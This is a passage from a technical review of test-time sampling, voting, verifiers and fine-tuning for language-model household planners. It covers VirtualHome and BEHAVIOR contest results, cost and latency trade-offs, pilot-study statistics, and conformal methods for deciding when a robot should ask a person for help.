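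Bao and colleagues present SingaX's other component, a judge that chooses among Qwen, Gemini and GPT outputs, as part of the system. The team's slides list it under "Other stuff we tried" and give no separate score for it. The contribution of best-of-N to the 81.4 on VirtualHome is therefore unknown and may be very small.

CtrlAct tried several kinds of training and kept only supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct examples. This gave near-perfect transition models from little data but only marginal gains on long plans. Reinforcement learning and activation steering, which shifts the model's activations as it generates text, both made the order of steps worse. For action sequencing, the team used best-of-N sampling instead, which raised success from 79 to 85 per cent. For goal interpretation, it wrote linguistic rules, for example that "wash clothes" need not mean that the clothes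 end up clean.

*Re2 Agent* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 and tests each plan before submitting it. A program checks the format, the names, the arguments and finally whether every step can run. If a check fails, the model receives the error report, turns the failure into a general rule and tries again with that rule in the prompt, up to five times. This is generate-and-test with external critics, except that the system keeps the rules as well as the error messages.

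### Level on VirtualHome, apart on BEHAVIOR

AxisTilted2 and SingaX were 0.3 points apart on VirtualHome. Both scored about 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from goal interpretation and transition modelling, where the output is not a plan. Knowing the benchmark's conventions helps on those tasks. An action's rules are the same for every request, so a team that has seen the right rules during development can put them into the weights or the prompt with much the same effect. The gains on action sequences (15 and 14 points) and subgoals (7 and 8) were smaller, but the two entries were just as close to each other.

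As systems improve, a larger share of their failed plans run to the end without reaching the goal, and only a goal check would find these errors. AxisTilted2's VirtualHome action sequences ran to the end 94.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal 82.6 per cent of the time, so about two thirds of the failed plans were executable. With Demirhan and Zadrozny's weaker models, the share was about one third.

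On BEHAVIOR, the fine-tuned system led SingaX by 11 points overall and by 13 to 18 points on every task except transition modelling. Bao and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 98.0 per cent on action sequencing and 99.5 per cent on transition modelling. They attribute these scores to the tasks being "strictly bounded".

Another possible explanation is that the final test reused the public BEHAVIOR activities, in which case the small model had probably trained on the answers. Every BEHAVIOR success rate in the published results, 25 figures for five systems, is a whole number, which points to a test of exactly 100 tasks. The public BEHAVIOR set, which all entrants had for development, also contains 100. Bao and colleagues do not say how many of the 4,745 hidden instructions came from each simulator, but the average plan length they give for the hidden set,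 8.76 steps, is the original VirtualHome figure. Training on the answers would make an F1 of 99.6 on goal interpretation easier to understand, since that score requires reproducing the annotators' choices almost perfectly.

This is an inference from rounding, and the organisers may have written 100 new activities. But Niu and colleagues noticed something similar, attributing their remaining gap on BEHAVIOR to problems with a "specific ground truth" that they could not fix without overfitting. The VirtualHome result is the safer guide to how either method performs on new tasks.

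CtrlAct's results also weaken the simple explanation of the BEHAVIOR gap. Its subgoal score of 96.0 was one point behind AxisTilted2 and 17 ahead of SingaX, although the team had found fine-tuning of little use for long plans. CtrlAct tried up to 500 candidates per task. Taking the best score from the other three teams on each BEHAVIOR task gives an average of about 92, so choosing the best of their methods for each task would close about 4 points of the 11-point gap.

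### Separating sampling from the rest

The leading systems all used different base models. The winner mixed small Qwen3 models with Gemini 3.0, SingaX queried up to three model families, and the Re2 Agent ran on GPT-5. All of them also used the official evaluator's feedback during development, and in the "training-free" systems that feedback went into the prompt. Someone building a system for a new household without an evaluator would have neither AxisTilted2's training data nor SingaX's error logs.

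A few of the teams' internal tests changed one thing at a time. The gains are in percentage points, and are approximate where the team gave only a rough figure.

| Change | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over four outputs, GPT-5-mini | VirtualHome goals | 4.4 |
| Vote over four outputs, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | VirtualHome goals | 0.2 |
| Best-of-N | Action sequencing | 6 |
| Corrections from the trained judge | VirtualHome subgoals | 1.5 |
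| Five similar solved tasks in the prompt, Gemini 3.0 | VirtualHome subgoals | 3.1 |
| Answer in free text first, then in JSON | VirtualHome goals | about 6 |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison in the contest. Pradeep and Sreekala used element-wise voting and tried different thresholds for keeping a goal. The best setting, which was stricter for object states than for relations and actions, raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 50.9 to 55.3. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 65.2 without voting and 65.4 with it, about ten points higher than GPT-5-mini with voting.

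A likely reason is that voting and fine-tuning correct the same error. Models that haven't been fine-tuned list intermediate states as goals, and a strict voting threshold removes those that appear in only some outputs. A fine-tuned model has already learned to leave them out, and its remaining mistakes probably recur in every sample. The gain for GPT-5-mini may also be slightly overstated if the team chose the threshold using the same tasks it reported scores on.

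CtrlAct's six-point gain is harder to interpret because Bao and colleagues do not say how they chose the best candidate. If they used the official evaluator, the 85 per cent is coverage, and a builder without the evaluator would score lower. The 85 per cent matches the team's final BEHAVIOR score, and the gain amounts to six more successful plans on 100 tasks.

Letting the model reason in free text before writing JSON helped, which agrees with the experiments on constrained decoding. Pradeep and Sreekala also found it better to treat VirtualHome plans as ordered lists than as JSON objects with artificial keys, which can lose a repeated walk action.

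Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single output trailed every leading system in Bao and colleagues' table, but those systems also had better prompts or training. On BEHAVIOR, small fine-tuned models scored highest. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that test-time computation is essential for embodied planning.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning also uses samples, but it changes the weights instead of choosing an output. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at one task. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. GRPO usually rescales these numbers as well. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model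 learns nothing from the group. Like best-of-N, this kind of training can't solve a task with no coverage, unless its reward gives partial credit.

Reinforcement learning did badly in the contest. Pradeep and Sreekala found GRPO unstable on VirtualHome goal interpretation and less effective than supervised fine-tuning, and CtrlAct's planning got worse under PPO, an older method. Bao and colleagues suggest that the causal dependencies of physical environments are too complex for a single reward number.

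Researchers still fine-tune household agents with reinforcement learning when the agent acts step by step and the simulator reports whether it finished. *AgentOPSD* (2026) trains Qwen2.5 models of three and seven billion parameters on ALFWorld with eight H800 processors. Its method tries to identify which turn in an attempt deserves the credit, because a reward at the end does not distinguish useful steps from wasted ones. The model can use a library of written skills during training but not afterwards. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) adds a GRPO stage to a planner that works from camera images, and its evaluation includes LangR, one of the two benchmarks on which Singhi and colleagues tested their verifier.

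The contest entries had to generate each output in one go, without observations, and the teams had a few months and a few hundred public tasks. Their failures are evidence about reinforcement learning under those conditions.

### Stronger models since the contest

The baseline in this comparison is now old. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten current models on 157 planning tasks from existing benchmarks, covering household work, navigation and scientific procedures. The models received no training for the tasks and had one attempt at each, but they could see the result of each operation before choosing the next.

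| Model | Planning tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 80.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 70.1 |
| Fable (Anthropic) | 63.7 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 48.4 |
| Sol (OpenAI) | 44.6 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2 |
| Qwen-397B (Alibaba) | 19.1 |
| Qwen-27B (Alibaba) | 19.1 |

The last three have public weights, so they are the ones a builder could fine-tune without restriction. The 49-point gap between the best of them and Astra is larger than any well-supported gain from voting on household plans. As in Nitarach's olympiad experiments, the choice of model matters more than the sampling method.

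Only eight of the 157 tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those eight came from the symbolic version of VirtualHome. Tasks of that type are therefore among the easiest in current use, though the version tested here may not match the contest's instructions. Another 39 tasks were each solved by only one or two models, so drawing candidates from several model families would have raised coverage. Asking a model to review its own work was unreliable here because the model sometimes reversed a correct judgement.

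Other recent scores vary as widely. On 220 interactive tasks in *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 77.7 per cent and the small GPT-5.4-nano 20.5 per cent, and people did better than all of them. On the Embodied Agent Interface, *ReCAPA* (2026) reports 77.0 per cent task success on BEHAVIOR action sequences and 53.0 per cent on subgoals, ahead of the o1-preview and Claude 4 models it was compared with. Both are far below AxisTilted2's 98.0 and 97.0 per cent.

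The contest returned in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Li and colleagues limited it to VirtualHome, a reasonable choice because a 0.6-billion-parameter model had left almost no room for improvement on BEHAVIOR. The host workshop's website (Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents, *Call for Papers*, 2026) lists the contest but names no winners. A sister contest had rules better suited to comparing training with sampling. EmbodiedBench (2026) invited its finalists to submit a fine-tuned model, a modified planning program around a model, or both. It capped open base models at ten billion parameters and banned commercial services, so a strong base model could not decide the result. Its website gives no final ranking either.

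### Training once or paying for every request

If training costs F, and a fine-tuned answer costs the same as one candidate, c, then fine-tuning becomes cheaper than drawing N candidates after

F / ((N − 1)c) requests

For SingaX, Niu and colleagues spent $17.41 on the open model Qwen3-235B-Thinking for the whole test phase, so c was about 0.37 cents for each of the 4,745 hidden instructions. Development cost another $3.75.

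AxisTilted2 did not publish its training costs, so F has to be a guess. Two H100 processors for a day, at an assumed $3 an hour each, cost $144. With five candidates per request, fine-tuning would then pay for itself after about 9,800 requests. One robot receiving 20 requests a day would reach that number in 16 months, and a fleet of a thousand in half a day. A 0.6-billion-parameter model costs far less per answer than a 235-billion-parameter model does per candidate, which lowers the break-even point. Making the training data raises it, because each example took up to eight rounds with a commercial model, and so does any change to the robot's actions that requires new training.

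Time can matter more than money for a robot. A system can generate candidates in parallel, but its judge has to wait for them, and a system like that of Singhi and colleagues repeats this cycle at every step. *What Can a VLA Learn from the Agent That Calls It?* (2026) measured the difference in robot navigation. A language-model agent first directed a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers then trained that model on 63 of the agent's sessions and ran it alone.

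| System | Episodes completed (%) | Median time (s) | Median language-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement model alone, before training | 38 | 196 | 0 |
| Language-model agent with movement model | 53 | 423 | 70,000 |
| Movement model alone, after training | 57 | 114 | 0 |

With 100 episodes, the difference between 53 and 57 per cent could be chance, but the savings are clear. If the 63 sessions were typical, they used about 4.4 million tokens, the same as 63 more episodes with the agent. The agent did no voting, so the example is about inference that uses many tokens in general. It is also about movement, which requires the same skills in every building. A general model is still worth the tokens it uses when a request resembles nothing in the training data.

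### Using both

Fine-tuning and sampling can address different parts of the problem. The most direct way to combine them is to sample from a fine-tuned model and vote, but the 0.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B suggests that voting then corrects few errors. Lei and Liang ranked the samples instead of voting, using VirtualHome goal interpretation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 274 tasks, and for each request the fine-tuned model wrote one greedy output and eight samples at two temperatures. They removed exact duplicates and kept the goal with the highest average log probability. A second round of training taught the model to give better goals higher probabilities than worse ones.

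The 274 training tasks gave that second round only 73 pairs of a better and a worse candidate to learn from, so on at least 201 tasks all the candidates were equally good. The model had already trained on these tasks, so new ones should produce more variety. In the dishwasher example, the greedy goal left out the soap, one sampled goal included it, and the probability score picked that goal even before the ranking training.

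Lei and Liang report better results than prompted models several times the size. But they scored the prompted models on all 342 public tasks and their own system on 68, which they had inspected repeatedly, and they trained their system only once. They acknowledge that the design does not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the candidates.

Another option is to train only the judge and leave the planner unchanged, as AxisTilted2 did for subgoals. This suits builders who use a commercial model as the planner and cannot change its weights. AxisTilted2's judge added 1.5 points to a system that already succeeded on more than three quarters of the tasks. The verifier of Singhi and colleagues produced larger gains for planners that started much lower.

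Sometimes neither method helps much without the other. On the long household tasks of Hong and colleagues, scoring candidates or updating the weights alone added only one or two points, while doing both added 23.

A system can also send different requests to different models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge on robot control, sent most tasks to a trained movement model and some of the hardest to OpenAI's Astra. It reports that on 14 hard tasks the trained model scored 0.108 and Astra 0.639, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team picked those tasks because the trained model did badly on them, which exaggerates the difference. Over all 100 tasks, the trained model alone scored 0.392 and the combination 0.446, although the team had time to include only some of Astra's results.

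Sampling can also supply training data. AxisTilted2 used a generate-and-test correction loop only during development, with up to eight attempts per task, and its small models then answered in one attempt. This approach needs a trustworthy check only while the data is being made, so it suits cases where a simulator is available in the laboratory but not in the kitchen. Without such a check, training on the winners of a vote would reinforce the model's most common mistakes, such as putting the chicken on the table.

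## Testing whether the procedure pays on a given task

Published gains come from other tasks, other prompts and often weaker models, so builders have to measure the gain on their own task. About 100 tasks are enough for a pilot if a person or a simulator with a goal check can mark the outcomes. Marking by hand can be quick. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) labelled 400 single robot decisions in about an hour and a half, and 400 multi-step tasks in four hours. The pilot tasks should resemble the requests the robot will get, including vague ones.

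For each task, the model writes one greedy answer and eight samples, or 900 outputs in all. The program stores every output with its check results, so the builder can work out most of what follows without calling the model again.

### What to measure

In a hypothetical pilot of 100 tasks, greedy decoding solves 50. Voting among the valid samples corrects 12 wrong greedy answers but replaces 7 right ones with wrong ones, so it solves 55. Coverage, the number of tasks where at least one of the eight samples is right, is 78. The vote fails on 23 of these, and no method of selecting among the samples could have solved the other 22 tasks.

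The builder should also measure how many wrong candidates each check accepts. Suppose that 368 of the 800 samples are right, 80 are malformed, 160 stop partway and 192 run to the end but miss the goal. The schema check then accepts 352 of the 432 wrong samples (81 per cent), and the executability check accepts 192 (44 per cent). These two percentages are the values of f in the acceptance formula.

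The same file can be used to estimate the accuracy of a smaller vote. For example, eight samples contain 56 groups of five, and the average result over those groups estimates the accuracy of a five-sample vote. Bahuguna estimated votes of up to 64 samples in this way. The builder should not pick the best setting and report its score from the same data. When Bahuguna chose the best number of votes for each question on half of the samples and scored it on the other half, accuracy fell by two to three points. It is safer to write prompts and set thresholds on a few dozen separate tasks, and to use the 100 tasks only once the settings are final.

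### Adding one component at a time

Testing the whole procedure against an old baseline doesn't show where a gain came from. The comparison by Xu and colleagues may have this problem. This table, which uses invented numbers, adds the parts separately.

| Configuration | Model calls per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, greedy | 1 | 44 |
| New prompt, greedy | 1 | 50 |
| New prompt, one random sample | 1 | 46 |
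| New prompt, sampling until one output passes the schema check | 1.1 | 49 |
| Vote among the valid outputs of 8 samples | 8 | 55 |
| Vote among the valid outputs of 16 samples | 16 | 56 |
| Verifier judges each of 8 samples once | 16 | 61 |

The eight-sample vote scores 11 points higher than the first row, but six of those points come from the prompt rather than the procedure. The fair comparison for the verifier is the 16-sample vote, because generating N candidates and judging each one M times takes N(M + 1) calls. If a judgement is much shorter than a plan, the builder should compare at equal numbers of tokens. The table should also include a single greedy answer from a larger model at the same price.

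### Is the gain real?

Greedy decoding and the vote were tested on the same tasks, so only the 19 tasks on which their results differ help show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 19 tosses is 94,184/524,288, or 0.18. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives p = 0.36 (McNemar's exact test).

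If the vote had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three, so the pilot does not show that the vote helps. With seven tasks spoiled, the vote would have had to correct at least 18 to bring p below 0.05. If the vote really corrects 12 per cent of tasks and spoils 7 per cent, a builder needs about 600 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of getting p below 0.05.

A high p-value doesn't show that two methods are equal. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheaper form of voting with the full vote on 3,600 pairs of results. The methods differed on only 20 pairs, 12 in favour of the cheaper one and 8 against, which gives p = 0.50. Because the other 3,580 pairs agreed, the range for the difference in accuracy was narrow, from −0.14 to +0.36 points. The range in the invented pilot is roughly −3 to +13 points, which includes both a useful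 gain and a small loss.

These calculations treat the samples as fixed, although a fresh set of eight could produce a different vote. Yang and colleagues note that their own intervals have the same limitation. Drawing the samples a second time takes 800 calls and shows how much the 55 changes.

The difference between 55 and 78 is much less uncertain, because a perfect selector solves every task that voting solves. The pilot may clearly show what to improve even if it doesn't show that voting is worthwhile.

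### Choosing what to change

| Pilot result | What to try |
|---|---|
| Most samples are malformed | Let the model reason freely, then enforce the schema on the final output; repeat the pilot |
| Coverage barely exceeds greedy accuracy | A better model, a better prompt or fine-tuning |
| Coverage is high but the vote is poor | A goal check, an executability check or a trained verifier |
| The vote spoils about as many answers as it corrects | Keep the greedy answer unless the winner has a clear lead |
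| Greedy, vote and coverage are all high | One greedy answer with a check |

The first thing to check is malformed output, because it distorts the other measurements. A sample that does not parse counts as a miss, so coverage can look low even if the model plans well. Coverage can also look low if the temperature is so low that all eight samples are the same. One more run at a higher temperature will show whether that is the cause.

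The invented pilot falls in the third row. An executability check would remove 240 of the 432 wrong samples and leave 560 samples, 66 per cent of them correct. If coverage had been 56 per cent instead of 78, even a perfect selector could have improved on greedy decoding by only six points, and the money would be better spent on the model.

### Calls and seconds

Computation grows with the number of calls, but the waiting time doesn't have to. Singhi and colleagues timed one step of VEGAS, generating all the candidates in parallel and then all the judgements in parallel.

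| Candidates | Judgements of each | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 24 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 48 | 6 |
| 16 | 5 | 96 | 8 |

Over a 20-step task, making 96 calls per step would mean a total delay of 160 seconds instead of 60. These figures assume enough graphics processors to run the calls in parallel. A robot that runs its model on one small on-board chip can't do that, so its delay will grow much closer to proportionally with the number of calls.

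Sampling only when necessary reduces the number of calls further. If the model answers every request greedily and draws N fresh samples for a share s of them, it averages 1 + Ns calls per request, or 3.4 for eight samples on 30 per cent of requests. The gating studies found that those requests are hard to pick.

### Stopping once the vote is settled

A vote is settled once the leading answer's margin exceeds the number of samples still to come. If the first three of five samples agree, for example, the last two cannot change the result.

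With larger votes, a program can stop sampling once the result is very likely, before it is certain. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time and tracks the counts of the top two answers, v₁ and v₂. It starts by assuming that the leader's true share of those two answers is equally likely to take any value. After the votes, that share has a beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. Sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes 95 per cent, which happens at 4–0, 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3. Across 17 sets of questions and three models, the rule needed 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote, usually of 40, and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy.

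The procedure still works on recent reasoning models. Park and colleagues tested it on six of them, and it scored 94.3 per cent against 94.4 for a full vote of 32 samples. It also cut the computation spent on attention, the part that grows fastest with length, by 56 per cent. The saving was 65 to 71 per cent on the two easier sets of problems and 42 to 48 per cent on the two hardest.

The 95 per cent is not an accurate estimate, however. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, simulated a question whose leading answer has a probability of 50 per cent and whose runner-up has 20 per cent. At the 95 per cent setting, the rule drew 24.6 samples on average and found the leader 99.5 per cent of the time. At a 70 per cent setting, it stopped after one sample, because the formula gives 75 per cent after a single vote, and it was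 right half the time. A rule given the typical spread of answers needed 12.4 samples on average at the 95 per cent setting and found the leader 96.4 per cent of the time. A pilot can measure this spread on similar requests.

Other rules use more than the counts:

- *Early-Stopping Self-Consistency*, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes it, stops when every answer in a recent window agrees.
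- Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, alternate written reasoning with a program that the computer runs, and stop when the two agree. Two samples settled 78.6 per cent of their arithmetic, finance and table questions. A household counterpart might compare a plan the model writes with one that a conventional planner finds, but they did not test plans.
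- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, read the model's probability for every answer at the end of each sample, and needed 46 to 96 per cent fewer samples than rules that see only the answers. The method requires a fixed list of answers, so it suits a choice among listed actions better than whole plans.

All these rules are designed to give the same result as a long vote, including its mistakes. Most also draw samples one after another, which takes longer than drawing them in parallel. To shorten the wait, a builder can draw four samples at a time and stop if all four agree, or start every sample at once and cancel the unfinished ones when the vote is settled. Cancelling may save a lot of time. In the mathematics runs that Park and colleagues collected, right answers took 5,575 tokens on average and wrong ones took 16,128, so the last samples to finish are often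 wrong.

### When a robot should ask instead

When the vote is close, the robot's next step should depend on where the candidate plans differ. If they disagree about the goal, as when half put the milk in the fridge and half leave it out for breakfast, only the person can settle it. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the fridge is already open, the robot should look. If they agree on the goal but differ on how to recover from a failed step, it should observe the room again and replan from there. Research systems make similar distinctions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about the action, and *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) lets a robot compare sizes or distances itself before asking the person.

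How thin is too thin depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a success be worth 1, a mistake cost c and a question cost a, and assume that the person's answer always leads to success. Acting on a vote that is right with probability q is then better than asking if

q > 1 − a/(1 + c)

Suppose the winning plan in the pilot got at least six of the eight votes on 40 of 100 tasks. It was right on 34 of those 40 (85 per cent), but much less often on the other 60. With c = 1 and a = 0.4, the threshold is 80 per cent, so the robot should act on the 40 tasks and ask about the other 60. With c = 4 and the same a, the threshold rises to 92 per cent, and the robot should ask every time. *MIGU* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for a single question about an object's colour, size, shape or position.

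An estimate from 40 tasks is rough, and the builder may want a guarantee. KnowNo, a system built by Ren and colleagues, provides one. The language model writes four possible next steps, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. On the calibration tasks, where the right option is known, the program records 1 minus the probability of the right option. For 85 per cent success with 100 calibration tasks, it takes the 86th smallest of these scores. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2 on new tasks. It acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do. This method is called conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then keeps more options and asks more often.

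The 85 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. Under the formula Ren and colleagues use, the true rate would typically fall between about 78 and 91 per cent for a particular set of 100 tasks, and between about 81 and 88 per cent for a set of 400. They used 400 tasks and set a slightly stricter threshold to compensate for this variation.

A real robot in an office kitchen, given deliberately ambiguous requests, succeeded on 51 per cent of them without help and 76 per cent with KnowNo, which asked for help on 67 per cent. A rule that trusted the model's raw probabilities asked for help on 81 per cent and had about the same success rate. The model, PaLM-2L, is now old, and a current one should need help less often. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, that the description of the scene is right and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses.

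Vote shares can replace the probabilities. Ren and colleagues tried uncalibrated shares from 20 differently prompted runs, and the shares did well at moderate success targets. In some scenarios, however, none of the 20 runs picked the right option, so no threshold above zero could have included it.

Decisions made in sequence need to be calibrated together, because the risk of a mistake builds up over the steps. KnowNo scores each calibration task by the lowest probability given to any of its correct steps. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold from complete runs of the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that decisions should have separate thresholds if their failures differ in severity, so a plan that uses the hob should not share a threshold with one that moves a cushion.

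Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do not assume that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their system samples ten movement sequences, predicts and describes the result of each, and adds "none of the above" as an option. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm. After calibration on 80 scenarios, asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points (three trials in 20) over the same approach without calibration. When the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people had to intervene on 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and decided when to intervene.

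None of this helps if the candidates are all based on the same misreading of the request. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) finds that current agents fail to recognise ambiguous questions, and that larger models, better prompts and fine-tuning bring only superficial gains. As a partial remedy, Yuan and colleagues' system first has the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judges the candidate movements under each one. If the robot is told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", all ten sampled movements might go to the right, but the system still considers that the user may be left-handed. Listing the possible meanings before a vote on "serve a meal" could likewise let the system offer the person a choice between the plate and the table, even if all eight plans had chosen the table.
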